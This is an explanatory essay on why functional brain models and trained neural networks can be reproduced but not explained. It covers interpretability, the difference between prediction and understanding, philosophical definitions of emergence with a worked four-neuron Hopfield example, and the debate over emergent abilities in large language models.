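# Functional brain models whose results can be reproduced but not explained

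## What a functional brain model is, and what it means to explain its results

A functional brain model is a simulated or trained network that performs tasks a brain performs, such as recognising an object, remembering a list of digits or finding the way back to a starting point. Neuroscientists build these models to connect what single nerve cells do with what a whole animal or person does. The word "functional" distinguishes them from simulations that only copy a brain's anatomy or electrical activity. Eliasmith (2014) made this distinction in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*. He pointed out that several very large simulations, including those of the Human Brain Project and IBM's Synapse Project, showed no interesting perceptual, motor or cognitive behaviour. That made them hard to compare with much of what neuroscientists know about brains.

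Researchers can read every connection strength in a functional brain model, record every simulated cell at every instant, and run the model again. Yet the people who built it may be unable to say why it behaves as it does. Missing data could account for this in a real brain, since nobody can record all of its cells, but not in a model. Either an explanation exists and nobody has found it yet, or having all the facts about a system is different from understanding it.

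### The parts, and three ways to put them together

The standard part of a functional brain model is a simple unit. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes it as multiplying each incoming signal by a number (the connection's weight), adding up the products and passing the sum through a nonlinear function. A common function, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The resulting number stands for the firing rate of an idealised neuron, and the weights loosely stand for synapses, the junctions through which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Real neurons communicate mostly in spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Some models include spikes too. Their neurons accumulate input until it crosses a threshold, then emit a pulse and reset.

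What separates one kind of functional brain model from another is mainly where the weights come from.

A modeller can design a functional brain model. In Eliasmith's method, the Neural Engineering Framework, the modeller writes down what a group of neurons should compute as a mathematical function, then solves for connection weights that make a population of spiking neurons approximate it. His group used this method to build Spaun, a model of 2.4 million spiking neurons. The builders of a designed model know what each part is for, so a surprise has to come from how the parts behave together or from errors in how the neurons approximate their functions.

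A modeller can also copy the wiring of a real animal from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The modeller then doesn't have to decide what any group of cells computes. The connectome shows which cells contact which others, and at how many points, but the modeller still has to estimate or assume the strength of each contact and the electrical properties of each cell.

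The modeller can instead train the network on a task. The weights start out as small random numbers. In supervised training, the most familiar kind, the network receives an input such as a photograph and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The errors shrink as this is repeated over many examples. Other training schemes replace the labelled answer with a missing piece of the input, which the network has to predict, or with a reward for good actions. Researchers then test the network on inputs that weren't used in training, because a network can fit its training examples too closely. The result is a task-trained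 network with perhaps millions of weights, none of them chosen by a person.

The three methods can be combined. For instance, a team can copy the wiring and train the connection strengths. It still matters which methods were used to build a given model, because what its builders don't know about it depends on the method.

### What it takes to reproduce a result

"The result is reproducible" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in what they prove.

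The weakest form of reproduction is a rerun, in which the same model with the same weights gives the same result again. If the simulation contains random noise, a rerun means getting the same pattern over many runs. This rules out little more than a reporting error or a freak run. If an effect depends on the unusual set of random weights from which a network started training, it will still appear in every rerun, because each one uses the same trained weights.

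To find out whether a result comes from a model's recipe or from one particular version of the model, someone has to rebuild it from the recipe. For a trained network, this means training again from new random starting weights. For a designed or copied model, it means constructing the simulation again from the functions or the wiring map. An effect that appears in nineteen of twenty rebuilt networks comes from the recipe, while an effect that appears in only one is particular to that network. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, extend this idea to every possible network that solves a given task, asking which features all of them would share and which are accidents of one network's learning history. In a similar study in biology, researchers counted and sampled the possible control networks that reproduce the yeast cell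 cycle. They found an enormous number, of which only 3% were more robust than the one yeast uses.

A rebuild by the original team can still repeat its mistakes, such as a bug in its code or an unreported analysis choice. Independent replication, in which other people write their own code and take their own measurements, guards against these. But if both teams use the same flawed measure, they will both find the same artefact.

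Rerunning a model, rebuilding it and replicating its result do not explain why the result occurs. A team can do all three for years without learning which parts of the model produce the result.

### Mechanism, origin and brain

"Why does the model do that?" can mean three different questions. The mechanism question is how the parts of the finished model produce the result. The origin question is why the model's design, wiring or training led to that mechanism rather than another. The brain question is whether a brain produces the matching result in the same way.

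A toy problem shows how reproducing a result differs from explaining it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) discusses the twisted XOR, a task that Jarvis and colleagues devised. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives the answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, with the two "yes" corners diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line can separate them from the two "no" corners. The twisted version adds a third coordinate, height, which lifts the "yes" corners above the "no" corners by a small gap, Δ. A network can then get the right answers either by using height alone or by treating the problem as ordinary XOR and dealing with each corner separately.

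Small ReLU networks can learn either solution, depending on the gap Δ. When Δ is large, training yields a network that represents the four points with two neurons in its middle layer and sorts them by height. When Δ is small, it yields a network with a separate neuron for each corner. Both networks give the same correct answers, but inspecting the middle layer shows which solution is in use, and this settles the question of mechanism. Ablation, which means disabling one neuron to see what changes, could check the finding. It should spoil the answer for a single corner in the one-per-corner network and for a whole class in the height network.

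It leaves open why the network arrives at one solution rather than the other. Jarvis and colleagues explained the switch as a race in which both solutions grow during training, at speeds that depend on Δ, and the faster one wins. Whittington and Dorrell explain the same switch by energy use. If strong activity and strong connections use energy, then which solution uses less depends on Δ (roughly because a network that relies on a tiny difference in height needs large weights to amplify it). A finished network with one neuron per corner looks the same under either account, so someone would have to watch the training or change its conditions to choose between them.

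Nothing so far is evidence of how an animal's brain solves such a problem. Its neurons might use either method or some other, and finding out requires recordings from animals. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that good behaviour can't replace such recordings, because very different internal processes can produce identical outputs. They propose measuring how much the neural responses of individual animals differ from one another, and counting a model as brain-like only if it differs from the animals by no more than that. By this standard, the best vision models come fairly close in monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, where their predictions reach about 90% of the level set by comparing animals with each other. The best models fall far short in dorsomedial frontal cortex.

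A model could pass that test and remain unexplained. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that once a network performs the task and accounts for the brain data, up to the limits of noise, researchers may still not understand its mechanism, and then have to study it much as they would study a brain. The questions aren't entirely separate, though. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that a few biological constraints, chiefly that firing rates cannot be negative and that energy is scarce, push trained networks towards the algorithms brains use. If so, an answer to the origin question would also be evidence on the brain question. They describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

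### A short recipe and a long result

The twisted XOR's mechanism was easy to see, but its origin was in dispute. With large trained networks, the origin is usually clear and the mechanism is hard to see. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) is the best-known statement of this problem. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines when teachers explain them. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can read them, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

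Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found similar rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books, and any short list leaves out a great deal that would still improve play. Object recognition, they argue, is more like Go. When engineers try to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they cannot easily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and people cannot make sense of even the shrunken versions. This is because the world is full of facts that follow from no principle. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. A network that handles such a world has to store these facts. The part short enough for people to understand and pass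 on is the network's architecture, cost function and learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would do better to ask how the brain learns to work than how it works.

They offer this as a conjecture. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks well enough for a programmer to write the finished network directly, without training, or may prove that this is impossible. Since 2019 the evidence has shifted somewhat toward the first possibility. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reviews work in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, which has traced multi-step circuits for arithmetic and for recalling facts inside language models. Researchers can also steer such a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity,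 so that the prompt "good" yields "bad" with one pattern and "bueno" with another. These are compact descriptions of something a trained network does, and the 2019 argument gave little reason to expect them.

They describe only pieces, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem. There may also be a limit to what can be explained. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning borrow each other's methods, cites proofs that a full account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With just thirty neurons, an experimenter could silence more than a billion different subsets. Because these proofs concern the worst case, they don't show that any particular network is beyond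 explanation, but they are a reason to doubt that patience alone will explain all of them.

### Saying something without running the model

Gao and Ganguli, like Lillicrap and Kording, start from the observation that researchers know every connection in a trained network, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history, yet still don't meaningfully understand the network. Gao and Ganguli add a standard for judging when researchers do understand it, which they take from the physicist Richard Feynman. By this standard, we understand a set of equations when we can say something about their solutions without solving them. For example, the equations of fluid flow are hard to solve, but a physicist can say without solving them that water in a full pipe speeds up where the pipe narrows.

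If a brain model is accurate down to the ion channels of every cell, but running it is the only way to find out what it will do, Gao and Ganguli would not say that anyone understands how its behaviour arises. The model gives its builders a second system to observe, which is more convenient than the brain. Understanding would require simpler models, ideally at several levels of detail, that predict the main features of the behaviour and so reveal which details matter.

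By this standard, the 100 lines of code do rather poorly. Someone who knows the recipe can make improved variants of the network, which is the kind of understanding Lillicrap and Kording value, but they usually have to train and run each variant to find out what it does. However, Gao and Ganguli list a few general statements that theorists can make without simulation, such as how the complexity of the functions a network can express grows with its depth.

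Lillicrap and Kording anticipated the proposal to explain a brain model through a series of simpler models. They argue that physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They grant that a simplified model might be useful, but say it could not itself do what the brain does in a complicated world. That is probably true, but it matters less than it seems to for explaining a particular result. An explanation of why a model makes one kind of memory error must let us predict, before anyone runs the model, when the error will appear and when it won't. The explanation doesn't have to be able to remember anything itself. Many of the things a network does can have short explanations even if the network as a whole is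 hard to describe compactly.

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) traces Feynman's standard from Werner Heisenberg to the philosopher Henk de Regt, who adds that whether scientists can meet it depends on their skills and background knowledge. A network that is opaque today may therefore be intelligible to people with better training. She also argues that there is a trade-off between understanding and accuracy, and gives the decoding of arm movements from the motor cortex as one example. For nearly three decades, researchers used an algorithm that assumed that each neuron's firing varies as a simple cosine of the intended direction of movement, and that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now think both assumptions are false. The algorithm was easy to understand and worked surprisingly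 well, but newer decoders outperform it and are harder to understand.

### Whether prediction and control are enough

One response is to doubt that anything is missing. Perhaps understanding neurons just means having a model that predicts what they will do and lets an experimenter control them. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, wrote that certain deep networks "constitute our current best understanding" of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects.

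They supported this claim with an experiment. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the team matched neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, with nodes in a trained network, between five and 40 neurons at a time. The network then generated images predicted to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images did not resemble natural objects. When animals viewed them, the target neurons were on average about 40% more active than they were for natural images, and for most of the neurons tested, the team could raise the target's activity with little effect on its neighbours. DiCarlo said the model is already useful "whether you understand how the model works or not", which is a more modest claim than the one in the 2018 abstract. The journal version, *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), calls the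 networks the most accurate models of that system in its opening sentence, which no longer mentions understanding.

The usual objection comes from astronomy. Ptolemy's system of epicycles, circles moving on circles, predicted the positions of the planets well for over a thousand years but was wrong about what moves them. Serre and Pavlick use it to warn neuroscientists that they risk replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity. A modern example is more informative because the experimenters knew the right answer. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on the results. It predicted future positions very accurately. When they trained it further to output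 the force acting on the planets, it produced nonsense, and the implied law of gravity changed with the subset of data they examined. Zador contrasts this with the equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which use four variables to predict the shape of a nerve impulse and also explain it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium leaving more slowly.

Prediction can still help with explanation. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain responses to films, acknowledges that neither goal implies the other but lists three ways prediction can contribute. Prediction provides a check on existing theories, clues about which properties make a model succeed, and easily generated simulated data for trying out hypotheses before testing them in a living brain.

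*Trading places* offers a way to narrow the gap between predicting a result and explaining it. A view now common in statistics and machine learning treats a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after an intervention. For example, the drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so a program might use headaches to predict whether a patient's symptoms have eased. If the patient takes a painkiller, the headache goes but the relief from Parkinson's symptoms stays, and the prediction fails. A prediction based on dopamine levels would still hold. The essay says that passing such tests is necessary for a causal explanation but not sufficient. Learning the mechanism requires measuring and manipulating the components.

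The V4 experiment tested the network on synthetic images very different from the natural photographs that earlier tests had mostly used. The predictions were still accurate enough to control neurons' activity, but their accuracy was about 54%, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. These results are evidence of how closely the network resembles the brain and where that resemblance weakens, but they add little to the explanation of how the network works. MIT News noted that it is difficult to determine exactly how the model recognises an object.

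## What emergence means in brain modelling and machine learning

When a network does something that nobody programmed into it, researchers often call the result emergent. People use the word for several different claims, although it sounds like an explanation of the mechanism because it attributes the result to the parts acting together. Some philosophers mean that nobody could deduce the result from complete knowledge of the parts. Many complexity scientists mean that it can be deduced, but only by running the system. Machine-learning researchers often mean just that large models have an ability that small ones lack. A network can fit one of these definitions but not the others, so readers learn little from the claim that a behaviour "emerged" until they know which definition the author means.

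### Knowing the laws without foreseeing the result

*More Is Different* (1972), a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, strongly influenced how scientists use the word "emergence". Anderson accepted that one set of fundamental laws governs all ordinary matter, including brains, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. In his view, new properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws.

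His first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to tunnel through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate, although in theory it should eventually. Sugar has about 40 atoms, and it no longer makes sense to expect a molecule of that size to invert. A sugar molecule made by a living organism spirals one way and stays that way. The same laws apply to all four molecules, but a chemist who studies sugar needs the idea of a left-handed or right-handed molecule and can ignore inversion.

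Anderson thought such properties could be explained. Physicists did explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in certain cold materials, though it took them 30 years after they had all the laws they needed. Anderson expected that working up from the parts to the whole would be nearly impossible in most sciences, but that working back from a known phenomenon to its causes could succeed. Similarly, even if nobody could have predicted a trained network's behaviour from its training recipe, researchers who know the behaviour may still be able to trace it to its causes.

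### Strong emergence

A more radical idea predates Anderson's essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the idea's most developed early form appears in a 1925 book by the philosopher C. D. Broad. He held that some properties of a whole cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts, studied alone or in other combinations. But he also held that the parts completely determine these properties.

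The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and mentions two familiar arguments for this. The first is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically possible. If these arguments are right, physics needs extra fundamental laws that connect physical states with conscious ones.

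No behaviour of a functional brain model is strongly emergent in this sense. A computer produces every output by arithmetic on stored numbers, so anyone with the weights, the input and enough time could work out the same output on paper. Chalmers lists connectionist networks (an older name for neural networks) among the systems whose high-level properties can be deduced from low-level ones, perhaps with great difficulty. His arguments bear on the claim that a simulated brain is conscious, but not on the claim that it makes human-like memory errors.

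The philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that science needs strong emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he objects that if a whole had causal powers that didn't come from its parts, it would be "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that philosophers who defended strong emergence kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old, which suggests that research on it was not thriving. Chalmers thinks consciousness is strongly emergent, but he too knows of no compelling evidence for strong emergence anywhere else.

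### Weak emergence and surprise

Bedau's alternative is weak emergence. He starts with a system made of parts and a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation". The only way to find out what the system will do at step 1,000 is to work through the 999 steps before it.

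He illustrates this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours were alive and otherwise dies. Some starting patterns are easy to predict. A block of four living cells never changes. A five-cell pattern called the glider cycles through four shapes and moves one cell diagonally each cycle, so its position after a million steps is easy to work out. The R pentomino also has five cells, but it grows irregularly, throws off gliders and leaves debris across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It stops changing its overall form after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells.

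Chalmers defines weak emergence differently, as a high-level phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles. He says this makes emergence a psychological property, which depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and how hard the observer finds the deduction. The two definitions classify some patterns in the Game of Life differently. A glider may well surprise a student who knows only the rules, so Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent, but once the student has followed one for four steps, its future is easy to derive. An expert who has watched the R pentomino a hundred times isn't surprised when it settles, but has no quicker way of deriving the result than the student does.

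Bedau's definition therefore separates emergence better from surprise, which fades. He insists that the need for simulation does not come from human limitations, since even a calculator of unlimited speed, like the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, would have to go through the steps. In a later paper, *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008), he describes weak emergence as a complex pattern in the causes themselves and rejects the view that calling something emergent only reflects our ignorance of a simpler explanation.

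In practice, though, ignorance is hard to rule out. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation. The evidence is that nobody has found another way, which is reasonable evidence for a pattern many people have studied but poor evidence for a network one team trained last year. A claim that a network's behaviour is weakly emergent can fail as soon as someone finds a shortcut.

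The definition is also too broad. Many arbitrary facts about a Game of Life grid, such as whether a given scatter of cells is alive at step 700, seem to need a simulation but are not worth calling emergent. Bedau accepts this and says that the scientific work is to find the interesting cases. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues instead that the definition should require a property to be both underivable without simulation and compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list of the system's states can capture the large-scale behaviour.

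Weak emergence is in some tension with the standard of understanding that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, which is being able to say something about a system's behaviour without running it. Where Bedau's definition strictly applies, nobody can do this from the rule alone, but researchers can still do it from experience. After watching many random grids, they can measure how often a glider appears within the first hundred steps and use that frequency to make predictions about grids they haven't run. Bedau thinks most laws about weakly emergent properties have to come from observation like this. But such a law gives only a frequency and does not explain why one grid produces a glider and another doesn't.

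### A simpler description that can replace the detailed one

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the main requirement for emergence is compressibility. A system must have a simpler, higher-level description that predicts its behaviour, so that someone using the description can ignore the details underneath. They say that such a description "screens off" the details. A new ability is not enough without one, however sudden or unexpected the ability is.

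Fluids are their standard example. A complete account of water in a pipe would track the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure, which let engineers predict the flow without tracking molecules. Nothing in this example has to happen suddenly. The physicist Ross McKenzie reaches a compatible conclusion in a long review, *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025, revised July 2026). He defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and says nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it. His test is much easier to pass, since shininess counts as emergent just because a piece of gold is shiny and a single gold atom isn't.

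Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, does the same;
- the system itself uses a compressed representation to work better;
- it develops a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities;
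- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complexity. In "knowledge-out" emergence, as in a crystal or a gas, complicated behaviour comes from large numbers of simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains and trained networks are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in large amounts of structured information from their surroundings and adjust every part individually through learning. This makes claims of emergence harder to support. When engineers train a network to recognise faces, its ability to do so is the intended result of the training. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it.

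Chalmers had made a similar point with an example from Douglas Hofstadter. A computer's operating system starts to overload when about 35 people are using it. The number 35 appears nowhere in the design, so this threshold seems emergent, while the calculations that programmers wrote into the system do not. In a task-trained network, the trained ability corresponds to those calculations. Better candidates for emergence are features that the training target did not specify, such as the grid-like cells that researchers have reported in networks trained to navigate. Krakauer and colleagues would still want to know what such cells do inside the network, because they think outward behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a knowledge-in system.

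### A memory that four neurons hold together

Some emergent behaviour has a complete explanation. The physicist John Hopfield knew that in magnets and fluids, large numbers of simple elements produce collective patterns that no element has alone. In his 1982 paper *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, he asked whether interacting neurons might produce useful computation in the same way, and suggested stable memories as one example (Havlík, 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*). Krakauer and colleagues also list this kind of memory as an emergent phenomenon.

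A network of four neurons is enough to show how it works. Each neuron has the value 1 or −1, and the memory to be stored is the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between two neurons is the product of their values in that pattern. Neurons 1 and 3 have the same value, so the weight between them is 1. Neurons 1 and 2 have opposite values, so theirs is −1. The six weights are:

- between neurons 1 and 2: −1
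- between neurons 1 and 3: 1
- between neurons 1 and 4: −1
- between neurons 2 and 3: −1
- between neurons 2 and 4: 1
- between neurons 3 and 4: −1

No neuron has a connection to itself. The neurons update one at a time. To update, a neuron multiplies the value of each other neuron by the weight of the connection between them and adds up the results. It takes the value 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its current value if the total is zero.

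Flipping the first value damages the memory, giving (−1, −1, 1, −1). When neuron 1 updates, it receives (−1)(−1) from neuron 2, (1)(1) from neuron 3 and (−1)(−1) from neuron 4. The total is 3, so neuron 1 switches back to 1, which restores the memory. If a healthy neuron updates first, it keeps its value, because it receives two correct inputs and only one wrong one. Neuron 2, for instance, receives 1 from the damaged neuron and −1 from each of the other two, for a total of −1, which matches its current value. The memory is then restored when neuron 1 updates.

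To explain why this works, Hopfield used a quantity called energy, by analogy with physics. For each of the six pairs of neurons, the two neurons' values are multiplied by the weight between them. The energy is the sum of these products with its sign reversed. In the stored pattern every product is 1, so the energy is −6. In the damaged pattern, the three pairs that include neuron 1 each give −1 and the other three each give 1, so the energy is 0. Restoring the memory therefore lowers the energy from 0 to −6.

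An update can never raise the energy. When a neuron updates, only the energy contributions of pairs that include it can change, and these add up to minus the neuron's value times its total input. The update rule gives the neuron the same sign as its input, which makes this sum as low as possible. Since each change of value lowers the energy and the network has only 16 possible states, the network must eventually stop changing. This holds for any number of neurons, as long as the weight between any two neurons is the same in both directions.

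It also tells us what the network will do before anyone runs it. With one stored pattern, the energy depends only on how many of the four values someone has flipped:

| Values flipped | Number of such states | Energy | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | The stored pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | The stored pattern or its mirror image, depending on which neuron updates first |
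| 3 | 4 | 0 | The mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | The mirror image |

The mirror image is (−1, 1, −1, 1). Nobody stored it, but it has the same energy as the stored pattern, because reversing all the values leaves the product for every pair unchanged. Someone who knows the energy formula would therefore expect a memory with three errors to turn into its exact opposite, though this might seem very odd to an observer who knew only the outward behaviour.

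This small network meets the requirement set by Krakauer and colleagues. The count of flipped values predicts where the network will settle without the individual states of the neurons, except in a tie, when one also has to know which neuron goes first. The same count would work for a thousand neurons that stored a single pattern. The neurons also hold the memory collectively, so without neuron 4, the other three can still repair a flipped value among themselves.

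By Bedau's strict definition, however, recall in this network isn't weakly emergent, because the energy formula is the kind of shortcut that he says must not exist. In a larger network with many overlapping memories, the formula still guarantees that the network will settle, but running it is often the only practical way to learn which memory it settles on. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is more useful to anyone who wants an explanation, because finding a simple description counts in favour of emergence, whereas under Bedau's definition it would disqualify the result.

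### Abilities that appear only in large language models

In machine learning, "emergence" now usually has another meaning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the around 100 papers that Berti and colleagues surveyed in 2025 equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as models or their training data grow.

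These jumps attracted attention because the overall performance of language models improves smoothly. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). As Havlík describes, Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that the loss on this task falls along a regular curve as engineers increase a model's size, training data and computing power. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude. Individual skills did not seem to follow such a curve. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

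Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed in 2023 that the scoring rule could create such jumps. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). A larger model with a per-token accuracy of 80% will succeed about 11% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 95% will succeed about 60% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a graph of whole-answer scores, even though per-token accuracy rises gradually.

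A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.1% success rate will most likely get none of 200 questions right. Its score is then zero, so on the graph it looks the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

The same arithmetic applies to the addition scores if each sum has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently of the others. Whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Digit accuracy would rise by about 22 percentage points from 6 to 13 billion parameters, a little more than one doubling, and by about 50 points from 13 to 175 billion, nearly four doublings. It would therefore grow more slowly per doubling during the apparent jump than before it. Real models may not behave this way, since carrying makes the digits depend on one another. Still, the three published scores alone are not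 evidence of a sudden change inside the models.

### Replies to the scoring argument

One reply is that whole answers are what matter. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user who needs correct addition can get it from a model with 175 billion parameters but not from one with 13 billion. Havlík similarly argues that changing the metric doesn't change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. He also finds it unfortunate to let the steepness of a curve decide whether a property is emergent. This is fair as far as usefulness goes, but Schaeffer and colleagues denied that the jump was unpredictable, not that larger models can do more. Unpredictability was part of Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence.

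A more serious reply comes from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in a paper updated in January 2025. They plotted abilities against a model's loss instead of its size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, then began to rise. This pattern remained when they used continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. They proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

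If they are right, there is something real to explain on those tasks, which is why a model that keeps getting better at predicting text goes so long without improving at the task. But their result also makes emergent abilities less mysterious, because the loss falls predictably. Once researchers know the threshold for a task, they can estimate when the next model will cross it. They can't do this for a task that no model has begun to master, because nobody knows the threshold yet.

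Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) offered a different explanation of the jumps. Researchers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before a question, and larger models are better at using them, a skill called in-context learning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. On this account, many apparently separate jumps are a single improvement that shows up on different tests.

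Havlík rejects this. In the first layer, he says, an example and a question are both just patterns of numbers, and nothing marks one part of the input as instruction and another as task. He concludes that the ability belongs to the model as a whole, whatever the prompt contains. But this doesn't answer Lu and colleagues, because experimenters can remove the examples from the prompt, keep the question and see whether the ability disappears. If it does, they have learned something about its cause, even if the neurons process both kinds of input the same way.

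Krakauer and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2025 and found both sides' evidence unsatisfactory. They note that some researchers have questioned how widely the scoring argument applies. They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions such as freezing. Freezing water involves changing one quantity, the temperature, but the "scale" of a language model combines huge numbers of interdependent weights with an enormous body of human text, so a jump on a graph may have many different causes. In their view, nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities in question are new, general, absent from simpler models and free of shortcuts such as memorised answers.

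Krakauer and colleagues would accept reorganisation inside the network as evidence of emergence, and they mention some candidates. In one study of language models, a sudden drop in loss coincided with the appearance of an internal structure for syntax. In unpublished work on image networks, Guth and Ménard studied double descent, in which larger networks first do better on new data, then worse, then better again. They found that the statistics of the learned weights changed from one mathematical form to another at the point where performance was worst. Krakauer and colleagues call this more persuasive than double descent alone, which also occurs in ordinary regression.

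OthelloGPT is a less clear case. Its makers trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. This would be a compact description that the network formed itself, without any increase in scale. However, a later study claimed that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose legal moves weak, and conclude that the case remains uncertain.

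### Whether the word explains anything

In a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the language of emergence. He argued that the usual definition (high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements), taken literally, fits everything in the universe larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent therefore explains it no better than saying that it isn't a quark. He complained that people offer the word as an answer and then stop asking, although the phenomenon is as mysterious as before.

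A reader suggested superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were examples too. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this exchange to argue that he had attacked confused versions of the idea and ignored its leading defenders. This criticism has some merit. Bedau's definition excludes the glider's path, and the definition of Krakauer and colleagues excludes any ability that comes without a simpler description, so neither definition counts everything above the level of quarks as emergent.

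*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, also on LessWrong, defends the term differently. It argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it means that consciousness arises from the interactions of simpler things that lack it. This is true, and in a network people can sometimes test the difference. Calling the four-neuron memory emergent, for example, implies that no single neuron stores it. If a programmer instead kept the same four values at one address in a computer's memory, erasing that address would destroy them all.

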